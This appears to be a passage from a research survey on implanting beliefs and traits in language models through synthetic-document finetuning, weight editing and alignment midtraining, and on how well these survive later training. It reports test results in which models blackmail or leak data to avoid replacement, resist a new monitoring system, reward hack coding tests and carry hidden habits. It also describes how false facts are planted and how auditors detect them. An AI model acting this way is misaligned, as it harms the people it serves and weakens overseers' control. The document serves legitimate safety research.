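θ_graft = θ_base + Δ_SDF + (θ_post − θ_base) = θ_post + Δ_SDF

The algebra is exact, but the assumption may be wrong. Suppose a single weight starts at 1 and post-training always moves it to 5. If SDF first raises the weight to 3, running post-training afterwards raises it by 2 to 5, erasing the effect of SDF. Grafting instead adds the SDF change of 2 to the post-trained weight of 5, giving 7. The two procedures would agree if SDF and post-training changed entirely separate weights and neither affected the other's training.

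A second assumption is that a change learned on one set of weights still has the intended effect when added to another. This is more plausible if what SDF teaches is largely independent of what post-training teaches. In one experiment, the update had little effect at its normal strength. When Nutter and colleagues trained a post-trained model directly on chats containing bad medical advice, 15.0% of its answers showed emergent misalignment. When they instead trained the pretrained model on those chats and added the resulting update to the post-trained model, only 0.13% of answers did at normal strength, but 15.8% did at three times that strength. They saw this mismatch only with chat data.

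### Less drift, but sometimes less of the intended behaviour

The table shows averages over the four hidden habits from AuditBench, including self-promotion and writing code that passes only the given tests. A judge scored how strongly each habit appeared. Ability is an average over tests of science, general knowledge, instruction following and tool use.

| Measure | Qwen3-14B: original / ordinary SDF / grafted | Llama 3.3 70B: original / ordinary SDF / grafted |
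|---|---|---|
| Belief in the documents' invented things | 25.1 / 95.1 / 98.1 | 38.5 / 94.8 / 97.8 |
| Shows the habit | 24.5 / 60.9 / 53.6 | 27.2 / 74.6 / 42.5 |
| Separation from made-up things | 87.4 / 31.4 / 69.7 | 78.0 / 22.6 / 66.1 |
| Decisiveness | 65.3 / 33.4 / 44.5 | 84.8 / 41.6 / 73.3 |
| Ability | 80.7 / 75.1 / 77.6 | 78.6 / 72.7 / 72.8 |

Grafting implanted the belief at least as strongly as ordinary SDF in both models, so a weaker belief can't explain its lower drift. However, it produced a weaker habit, especially in Llama, where the habit score rose by 15 points, compared with 47 under ordinary SDF. Further training to hide the habit nearly closed this gap, possibly because that training included examples of the habit. Both methods reduced ability, and neither was consistently better. After the training to hide the habit, Qwen had lost 10.8 points with grafting and 9.1 with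 ordinary SDF.

The masked document tag is an easier way to reduce drift. On Qwen3-14B, it cut belief in made-up things after ordinary SDF from 58.8% to 27.7%, close to the 23.2% for grafting without a tag. Combining the tag with grafting lowered it to 9.7%. The tag reduced the habit score by 9.6 points with grafting, a little less than with ordinary SDF. A developer who can't get the pretrained weights may therefore find the tag alone sufficient, if some loss of behaviour is acceptable.

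#### False facts at matched belief

Comparing two methods is misleading if one implants the belief more strongly, since stronger training usually does more damage. To avoid this, Nutter and colleagues compared the grafted Qwen3-14B with an earlier checkpoint of the ordinary SDF run that had a similar belief rate. They tested five false facts, including that Ed Sheeran won at the Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a Python textbook. The belief rate is the average over 50 questions per fact, including multiple-choice questions and conversations that challenge the belief.

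| Measure | Original | Ordinary SDF, full run | Ordinary SDF, matched | Grafted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief rate | 9.8 | 92.8 | 84.2 | 81.8 |
| Ability | 78.9 | 63.6 | 66.3 | 78.1 |
| Separation from made-up things | 87.3 | 67.4 | 60.3 | 80.5 |
| Decisiveness | 65.3 | 30.6 | 33.1 | 60.1 |

This is the best evidence for grafting, because grafting kept almost all of the model's ability at nearly the same belief rate. Stopping ordinary SDF early hardly helped, and separation was worse at the earlier checkpoint than at the end. In the full comparison, grafting avoided 73% of the drift when measured only by belief in made-up things, and 66% when measured by separation, which also counts lost belief in real things.

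Half of the training examples in this experiment were web documents or instruction-following chats. Ordinary SDF still reduced the model's separation by 20 points and its decisiveness by more than half, so mixing in other data doesn't fully prevent this damage.

#### A larger model and later checkpoints

Nutter and colleagues also tested one habit on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model with 284 billion weights. Separation fell only from 83.8 to 77.0 with ordinary SDF and to 79.5 with grafting. Decisiveness fell from 67.7 to 56.8 with ordinary SDF and to 63.4 with grafting. Grafting produced slightly more of the habit, scoring 54.3 against 50.3 for ordinary SDF, and ability was nearly equal under the two methods.

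The small drift is weak evidence that large models resist damage. Belief in the things invented in the documents reached only about 75%, compared with at least 94% in the smaller models, and the researchers hadn't tuned the training settings for this model. They also ran each method only once.

To test whether any earlier checkpoint would work, the team trained adapters at several stages of Olmo 3 32B and added each adapter to the checkpoints from the other stages. Only the adapter trained before post-training preserved coherence. On the final Instruct model, it left separation at 69.5, close to the original 72.1, while adapters trained at later stages left it between 41.8 and 48.7. That early adapter worked on every later checkpoint, so a developer can train it once and reuse it as post-training continues.

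But the grafted Olmo model barely acquired the belief. In its own written answers, it never treated the documents' invented things as real, whereas the ordinary SDF model did so 90% of the time. Its habit score was also lower (42.4 versus 57.0). The grafted model probably stayed more coherent partly because it had learned so little.

### Comparison with real midtraining

Testing grafting against the procedure it imitates requires a model that has gone through both midtraining and post-training. Nutter and colleagues made one by training Qwen3-14B-Base on equal amounts of synthetic documents about animal welfare and educational web text, then post-training it on 200,000 examples. A control model received only web text before the same post-training. For the graft, they subtracted the control's midtrained weights from those of the model trained on the documents, so that the update wouldn't include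 what both had learned from web text:

θ_graft = θ_control,post + (θ_documents,mid − θ_control,mid)

| Measure | Control | Midtrained | Ordinary SDF | Grafted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shows concern for animal welfare | 28.6 | 45.9 | 65.8 | 72.4 |
| Decisiveness | 17.6 | 16.3 | 10.8 | 14.3 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 74.9 | 73.7 | 54.3 | 63.7 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 81.8 | 91.8 | 2.5 | 64.5 |
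| Refuses safe requests | 5.0 | 7.4 | 47.0 | 31.8 |

The grafted model was closer to the midtrained model than the ordinary SDF model was on every measure of damage in the table, but it still differed greatly from the midtrained model. It refused almost a third of safe requests and expressed the habit much more strongly than the midtrained model did. Its belief in made-up things averaged 50%, compared with 61% after ordinary SDF, while midtraining raised this belief by only 5 points over the control.

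The collapse in mathematics also depended on the learning rate. At a fifth of the main rate, the model trained with ordinary SDF scored 87% on GSM8K and 56.7 for the habit. The habit was weaker than at the main rate but still stronger than in the midtrained model. A developer who sees this kind of collapse should therefore try a lower learning rate before blaming the method.

A second comparison used Nemotron Super, a model with 120 billion weights that another team had midtrained on documents about a constitution. After post-training with reinforcement learning, the control model blackmailed someone in 45% of runs of a test scenario and the midtrained model in 32.5%. The grafted model did so in 0.2%. Grafting therefore correctly predicted that the documents reduce blackmail but greatly overestimated the reduction. This is the same failure as in the single-weight example, where real post-training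 removes an effect that grafting preserves. Nutter and colleagues recommend grafting as a way to find the direction of an effect before a full midtraining run, not as a replacement for one.

### Readable traces and unrealistic test models

The activation differences that revealed Slocum and colleagues' implanted fact on unrelated web pages also give away the subject of many other narrowly trained models. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, the researchers averaged these differences over 10,000 samples of ordinary text, separately for each of the first five tokens:

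δ = average of (h_after − h_before)

They then translated δ into words and used it as a steering vector. When they asked a Gemma 3 model trained on the false cake facts for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, steering with δ made it write about a method for baking cakes.

The team gave this activation information to an AI agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what 33 finetuned models had learned. With five questions to each model, the agent identified the general subject for 91% of them. Without the activation information, it identified the subject for only 39%, even with 50 questions. The agent gave a largely correct detailed description for 30% of the models when it had the information and 1% when it didn't.

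The most likely cause is overfitting, in which the model represents the documents' subject all the time. To test this, the researchers replaced the part of the finetuned activation that lies along δ with the original model's value:

h_new = P h_before + (I − P) h_after, where P = δδᵀ/‖δ‖²

This made all three models tested worse at predicting their finetuning data but made two of them better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if the constant signal is useful only for the narrow training set. The third, Gemma 3 1B, had changed so much in training that replacing its activations in other directions also disrupted it.

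Models can also bring up the subject of their training documents in unrelated text. Arcadia's team examined 18,584 completions from Qwen models trained on AuditBench documents about a fictional AI called PRISM-4. Of these, 15.2% mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional developer. In a sample of 300 completions with such mentions, 41% of the mentions had no connection to the prompt.

Safety researchers often use narrowly finetuned models as stand-ins for models that acquire a bad trait in normal training, but the traces left by narrow finetuning can make this misleading. In the activation experiments, broad chat training left few or no detectable traces. The traces of narrow finetuning remained readable even when the researchers compared the finetuned chat model with its pretrained version, so that the difference also included all of the chat training. An auditing tool that finds an implanted belief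 by reading these traces might therefore fail on a model that picked up the same belief from varied data.

After an equal amount of ordinary text was added to the training set, the agent could no longer reliably identify the subject. But in Llama 3.2 1B, even one part ordinary text to ten parts documents also weakened the false belief. The paper recommends mixing in as much unrelated text as the belief can withstand, and warns that other artefacts may remain.

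Damage to beliefs and preferences can also confound experiments on behaviour. Suppose researchers train a model to lie about one subject and find that it also says false things about others. Nutter and colleagues point out that the dishonesty may have spread, or the model may just have become worse at distinguishing what is real. Training a second model on the same number of documents about a harmless false claim would help to separate these explanations, provided the researchers check that both models show similar reality drift and loss of decisiveness.

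## Whether implanted beliefs survive further training

Developers often keep training a model after implanting a belief, and the later training may be unrelated to it. A model taught that cakes bake at 450°F might still give that temperature when asked, but this doesn't guarantee that it will act on the belief, such as by using 450°F in code for a smart oven. An implanted belief can also change what the model learns from later training. If documents have taught a model that good bakers value speed, training it on a few chats that recommend 450°F might lead it to favor speed more generally and recommend quick methods for bread too.

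Studies of weight edits mostly test recall. Studies of beliefs about a model's own conduct test action and the effect on later learning.

### Retention and overall success

Retention is the share of initially successful edits that still work after further training:

retention = (edits that succeed both before and after) / (edits that succeed before)

The overall success rate can understate how many edits finetuning erases. Suppose a developer makes 100 edits and 80 succeed. After finetuning, 60 of those 80 still succeed, and 12 of the 20 failed edits start to work. The success rate falls only from 80% to 72%, but the model has lost 20 of its 80 working edits, so retention is 75%.

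### Weight edits after finetuning

Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, edited 50 facts in GPT-2 XL and 50 in Llama 3 8B, then finetuned both models on unrelated material. They removed training text that shared keywords with the facts so that it couldn't contradict an edit directly. Their editing methods included ROME, ordinary finetuning of a single layer, and MALMEN, which trains a separate network to calculate the weight changes. Every edit worked at first, so retention equals the success rate after the later finetuning. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B after finetuning on instructions and answers.

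| Editor | Edited facts retained | Pretrained facts retained |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37.4% | 82.4% |
| Finetuning one layer | 63.4% | 83.1% |
| MALMEN | 81.5% | 81.7% |

MALMEN edits survive finetuning less well than their near-tie with pretrained knowledge suggests. Most of the loss in pretrained facts occurred during editing. Finetuning then changed those facts very little, but it removed almost a fifth of the MALMEN edits.

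An edit can also fade even when the model initially gives the new answer a high probability. In one example, ROME edited GPT-2 XL to name Apple as the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5, and the model gave "Apple" a probability of 99.2%. Further training on web text reduced this to 29.7% after less than half an epoch and to 4.9% after 1.2 epochs. "Intel" became the most likely answer, and the correct answer, "Microsoft", didn't return to the top three.

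The kind of finetuning also affected how well edits survived. In GPT-2 XL, ROME's edits survived poorly after training on web text, film reviews or instructions, but they survived better than other editing methods' edits after training on short factual statements in the same format as the edits. Wen and Zhang suspect that ROME ties a fact to that format. Pretraining presents a fact in many wordings, which may be why pretrained facts last longer.

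Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, ran a much larger comparison, with 254 combinations of model, editor, number of edits and finetuning method. They made 100 to 10,000 edits with MEMIT, AlphaEdit or MEND, which also uses a trained network to produce edits. They then finetuned the models, mostly on commonsense questions, either by updating all the weights or by training a LoRA adapter or its variant DoRA. Some of their results on zsRE follow, where an edit succeeds if the new answer is the model's most likely one.

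| Model | Editor and edits | Finetuning | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | MEMIT, 100 | LoRA | 86.0% | 76.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | AlphaEdit, 100 | LoRA | 93.3% | 58.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | AlphaEdit, 1,000 | LoRA | 93.2% | 50.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MEND, 1,000 | DoRA | 82.2% | 63.4% |
| GPT-J | MEMIT, 10,000 | LoRA | 96.6% | 66.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT, 1,000 | All weights | 77.9% | 81.2% |

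Updating all the weights cut success by an average of 38% of its starting value, compared with 30% for DoRA and 29% for LoRA. But the 38% average combines a loss of about 5% in GPT-J with one of 74% in Llama 2, so it doesn't reliably predict the loss in any particular model.

The scoring rule also affects how durable an edit looks. After 10,000 MEMIT edits and LoRA finetuning, GPT-J's edit success fell by 30 points on zsRE but by less than 5 on CounterFact. To pass on CounterFact, the new answer only has to be more likely than the old one, so an edit can weaken considerably before it fails.

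Cheng and colleagues also report the share of successful edits each model lost, which is 1 minus retention. The highest share they highlight is 25.27%, for GPT-J after 10,000 AlphaEdit edits and LoRA finetuning. But the success rate for the same run fell from 89.8% to 50.0%, and losing 25.27% of the successful edits would have left it at 67% or higher. Either the loss figure and the success rates use different scoring or one is wrong, so the paper is better evidence that finetuning erases edits than of how many it erases.

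#### Why AlphaEdit's edits may be fragile

AlphaEdit writes new facts in directions that existing knowledge barely uses. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this protects the old knowledge but leaves the edits vulnerable, because finetuning can change those directions without raising the training loss.

This explanation is incomplete, because finetuning also has little reason to change directions that its data doesn't use. If L is the loss and a module computes v = Wk, then the gradient for W is

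(∂L/∂v) kᵀ

so a training example pushes W only along directions present in its own key k.

Finetuning might instead damage the edit by changing its key. In the earlier two-dimensional example of weight edits, both ROME and AlphaEdit raise the first entry of the output for key (1, 1) from 1 to 3. If finetuning changes the layers before the edited one so that the key becomes (1, 0.5), AlphaEdit's addition to the output shrinks from 2 to 1, while ROME's shrinks only to 4/3. AlphaEdit loses more because it relies entirely on the key's second entry, which is the unprotected part. If the first entry shrank instead, AlphaEdit would do better than ROME. This explanation works only if finetuning disturbs the unprotected part of keys more than the rest, which nobody has measured.

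Wen and Zhang's experiments with frozen layers are consistent with edits being lost because finetuning changes the key. They edited layer 1 of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers and then finetuned only the layers after the 40th, which can't affect the key. The edits lasted as well as pretrained facts. Wen and Zhang trained each version until it reached the same loss on the new data, so the better retention doesn't come from stopping training early. Freezing most of the model makes it slower to train and limits what it can learn.

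#### Edits that start to work

Finetuning sometimes makes a failed edit succeed, as the GPT-2 XL row in the table suggests. One edit should have made the model give English as Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue, but the edited model answered "United States". After finetuning on unrelated questions, it answered "English".

Cheng and colleagues think that edits made in the same batch can suppress one another. If another edit had made "English" less likely, finetuning could erase that edit and let the one about Darrieux take effect. They also noticed that the answers that survive or emerge tend to be common words, such as "English" and "piano", while rarer ones, such as "Lecanorales", an order of fungi, tend to disappear. A general drift towards common words would produce some of the same successes even if edits didn't conflict. They looked at individual examples and didn't test either explanation.

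### Removing an edit on purpose

A developer who suspects a planted false fact may want to erase it by finetuning. Cheng and colleagues tried finetuning only the layers that AlphaEdit had changed in Llama 2. Edit success on CounterFact fell from 96% to 66% with 100 edits, and from 100% to 57.8% with 1,000. Finetuning only the other layers reduced it to 72% and 60.3%, respectively. Because this left the edited weights unchanged, the drop must have come from changes in their inputs or in how later layers used their output.

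The paper concludes that both selective methods remove more edits than finetuning the whole model, but the comparison looks unreliable. The success rates it gives for finetuning all of Llama 2's layers, 98% and 90.55%, are identical to its main results for GPT-2 XL with DoRA, while its main results for Llama 2 with adapters are between 52% and 66%. If the lower figures are the right ones, selective finetuning removes about as many edits as finetuning every layer, and reduces the model's ability more. Models with only the edited layers finetuned scored about 65% on the commonsense questions, compared with 81% when all layers were finetuned.

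Removal was also far from complete, since the unedited model chose the new answers only 20% of the time. Erasing an edit doesn't restore the old belief. When one model lost the edited answer "Philadelphia", it answered "London" instead of the original "Paris". A developer who wants the old belief back needs to restore the old weights or make a new correction.

### Documents that change what later training teaches

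A model's belief about itself can be useful even if nobody asks about it, because it may determine what the model learns from later training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Model Spec Midtraining* using documents about a model spec, a text that sets out how a model should behave. They trained on these documents after pretraining and before training on chats that demonstrate the behaviour.

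In their simplest experiment, they trained two copies of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on different documents about the same cheese preferences. One set explained the preferences by a taste for affordable things, and the other by a liking for American culture. They then trained both copies on the same chats, which stated preferences such as cream cheese over Brie.

The chats mentioned neither value, yet the first copy came to prefer affordable art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics. Copies trained on the documents but not on the cheese chats showed their value less strongly. The documents therefore affected what the model learned from the chats, in addition to planting a preference that survived later training.

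Li and colleagues then tried a spec about self-preservation, which explained, for example, how fear of being shut down can distort judgement. In the test, the model was in charge of a company's email and discovered that it might be replaced. It could harm people or leak data to prevent this. The table shows how often it did something harmful.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 68% | 54% |
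| Chats with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then chats | 5% | 7% |

Without the documents, which totaled 41 million tokens, Qwen2.5-32B also needed about 40 times as many chats to do as well. But when Qwen3-32B was trained on up to 80,000 chats with written reasoning, harmful actions were close to zero with or without the documents. Enough later training may make the documents unnecessary, or the test may have become too easy to show a difference.

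### Traits that a model can state before it acts on them

Google DeepMind adapted this method to give Gemini 3 Flash a set of good traits. The researchers asked open questions, such as which principles should guide how a language model deals with people, and scored each point in the answer from 0 to 2 for how well it matched the intended traits. Training on documents improved these scores much more than chat training did. But the early models trained on documents didn't reliably show the traits in conversation.

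The team spent weeks on attempts that failed, often because the documents badly damaged the model's abilities. Later versions did better. The team tested them on situations unlike the training data, including a user with escalating delusions and an agent under pressure to break a rule. Documents helped on most of these tests and often added to the gain from chat training.

Starting from a pretrained model instead of a post-trained one seemed to help, perhaps because the model then had no chat skills to lose when trained on the documents. It also made the results easier to interpret, because in some tests a model that has forgotten how to call a tool looks the same as one that refuses to misuse it.

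How the documents were written could also teach the model the wrong lesson. In many early documents, a character criticised Gemini and then realised it had been right, which the team thinks confused the message. Repetition caused a similar problem in chat data, where examples of the model sensibly asking for clarification taught it to do so even for "What is 1+1?" The team recommends planning which trait each document shows, how the trait appears and why the action reflects it, but didn't test these recommendations individually.

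### The same documents in a small model and a larger one

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested in *Alignment Pretraining* whether training on text about AIs affects how a model behaves when it plays the role of an AI. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 500 billion tokens, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. In some versions, about 1% of the text was synthetic documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and takes either the good or the bad option.

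Each test question offered a choice between two actions, such as building a successor loyal to the AI's developers or one loyal to the AI itself. The table shows how often each model picked the bad action before post-training. The researchers had written documents for the scenarios in the first set of questions but not for those in the second.

| Pretraining text | Scenarios in the documents | New scenarios |
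|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

All the models then received the same post-training on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The effect therefore survived substantial chat training. Tice and colleagues did not test the long reinforcement learning now used to teach models to reason, and their models were too small for realistic agent tasks.

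OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) supplied both. The researchers took 230,000 of the same documents, about 340 million tokens, and trained one copy of a model similar in size to OpenAI's o4-mini on the good examples and another on the bad ones. A third copy skipped this step. All three then learned mathematics, coding and reasoning through finetuning and reinforcement learning. The researchers left out safety training so that it wouldn't hide the effect of the documents.

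- On Tice and colleagues' questions, the three models came out in the expected order, with good examples best and bad examples worst. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and smaller again on the new scenarios.
- In ordinary chat tests, good and bad examples mostly had similar effects. Both models did at least as well as the copy that skipped the documents.
- In agent tests, such as impossible coding tasks that tempt a model to cheat, the three had about the same average score.

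The chat results suggest that the documents made AI safety more salient without teaching the model which choice to make. OpenAI considers this possible, and also suggests that reading about bad behaviour may help a model learn to avoid it more efficiently during reinforcement learning. Similarly, Tice and colleagues found that their model trained on bad examples was better behaved after post-training than the one trained on ordinary text.

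OpenAI's result is often better described as limited generalization than as a loss of the implanted beliefs. After reinforcement learning, the documents still visibly affected answers to questions that resembled them, but they may never have affected behavior in the agent tests.

The Nemotron model midtrained on documents about a constitution shows more direct evidence of erosion. Before any post-training, the team that made it found blackmail in 0% of runs, compared with 19% for a control model. Nutter and colleagues measured 31.5% for the midtrained model and 37% for the control after chat finetuning, and 32.5% and 45% after reinforcement learning. With 400 runs per model, the 5.5-point gap after finetuning could be chance, but the 12.5-point gap after reinforcement learning is very unlikely to be, so the documents still had an effect at the end.

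### Adding an association and breaking one

The document experiments above mostly try to strengthen behaviour that later training either encourages or leaves alone. Jose and Stastny instead tried to block an effect of later training. Models that learn to reward hack often become misaligned in other ways, probably because pretraining has linked cheating with bad character. Their documents presented reward hacking as acceptable, which should have weakened this link. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with wrong tests, which the models could pass only by cheating, for instance by ending the program before the tests ran. But the models that had read the documents became more misaligned than those that hadn't.

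The same message protected models when it was in the prompt, although training on 56,000 documents conveying it had not. Jose and Stastny told another set of models during reinforcement learning that cheating was acceptable in this case, a technique called inoculation prompting. Those models cheated just as much but ended up about as well behaved as models that had never learned to cheat.

To test whether documents could influence reinforcement learning at all, the researchers wrote 19,000 documents describing reward hackers as consequentialists, people who judge actions by their results. The original model did not strongly associate the two. After training on the documents and then learning to cheat through reinforcement learning, the model gave consequentialist reasons for its ethical choices much more often. Neither the documents nor the reinforcement learning had this effect alone.

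The new association therefore survived reinforcement learning and shaped what the model learned from it, but the attempt to break an old association backfired. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened the link between reward hacking and misalignment, and that this outweighed any protection the documents gave. This has some support, because the model trained on the documents was already more willing to use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system before any reinforcement learning. But the model may instead have treated the documents' message as bad and acted accordingly.

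The two sets of documents differ in how broad a change they aim for, as well as in whether the association was new. Making a model more consequentialist is a narrow change, whereas preventing misalignment means changing how the model generalises across many situations. The study also used one model, one set of coding problems and LoRA adapters, so it leaves open whether a larger or more specific set of documents could break the link.

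### Why the studies disagree

| Study | What the documents taught | Tokens | Later training | Effect afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | A spec and the reasons for it | 41 million | Chats that follow the spec | Large in agent tests |
| Tice and colleagues | AIs make good choices | 500 million to 5.5 billion | Chats and preference pairs | Large on similar questions |
| OpenAI | AIs make good choices | 340 million | Reasoning, without safety training | Small on similar questions, unclear elsewhere |
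| Jose and Stastny | Reward hacking is acceptable | 200 million | Learning to reward hack | The opposite of the one intended |
| Jose and Stastny | Reward hackers are consequentialists | 59 million | Learning to reward hack | As intended |

The number of tokens doesn't explain the pattern. OpenAI used about eight times as many as Li and colleagues, and Jose and Stastny's unsuccessful set was more than three times the size of their successful one. Kutasov and colleagues reduced misaligned behaviour in a Claude model with only 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs. Larger sets worked better in their study, though, so quantity may matter once the other choices are right.

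Tice and colleagues compared adding documents throughout pretraining with adding a tenth as many at the very end. After post-training, the first group of models chose badly 13.2% of the time and the second 15.2%. The training stage is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for OpenAI's weak results from adding documents during midtraining, although Tice and colleagues used much smaller models. Stage also can't explain why Jose and Stastny's two results differ, because they gave both sets of documents to the same post-trained model.

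The documents' content is a better candidate explanation. Li and colleagues' documents explain what the model itself should value and why, while the documents OpenAI used describe the choices of various fictional AIs. Li and colleagues also tested the effect of content directly, keeping the amount of text equal. After training on a spec containing only rules, Qwen2.5-32B twisted its own rules to justify harm in 20% of cases. Adding more detailed rules reduced this to 12%, and adding explanations reduced it to 2%. Fiction itself isn't the problem, since Kutasov and colleagues' stories were openly fictional.

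Li and colleagues followed their documents with chats that put the same values into practice, and the combination worked far better than either alone. OpenAI's later training gave the model no such practice. But practice isn't always essential, because Kutasov and colleagues' stories helped even when only general chat training followed. They also report that gains from their documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

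Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. Documents about good conduct reduced blackmail in Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, in the midtrained Nemotron model, and in OpenAI's study. In OpenAI's study, blackmail was the only chat test on which good examples clearly worked better than bad ones. Kutasov and colleagues think that a model treats the blackmail scenario as the start of a dramatic story about an AI and responds based on what it has learned about how such stories go. If so, documents about AIs should have a strong effect on the blackmail test and a weaker one on a coding task that doesn't resemble a story.

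Differences between the test questions and the training documents probably explain most of OpenAI's weak results, because the same three models showed the effect on questions similar to the documents and lost it on questions that were less similar. This doesn't explain why Li and colleagues' models, trained on documents and simple chats, behaved so much better in long agent tasks. Both their documents and their later training differed from OpenAI's. Training copies of one model on every combination of the two would separate their effects, but none of these teams has done so.
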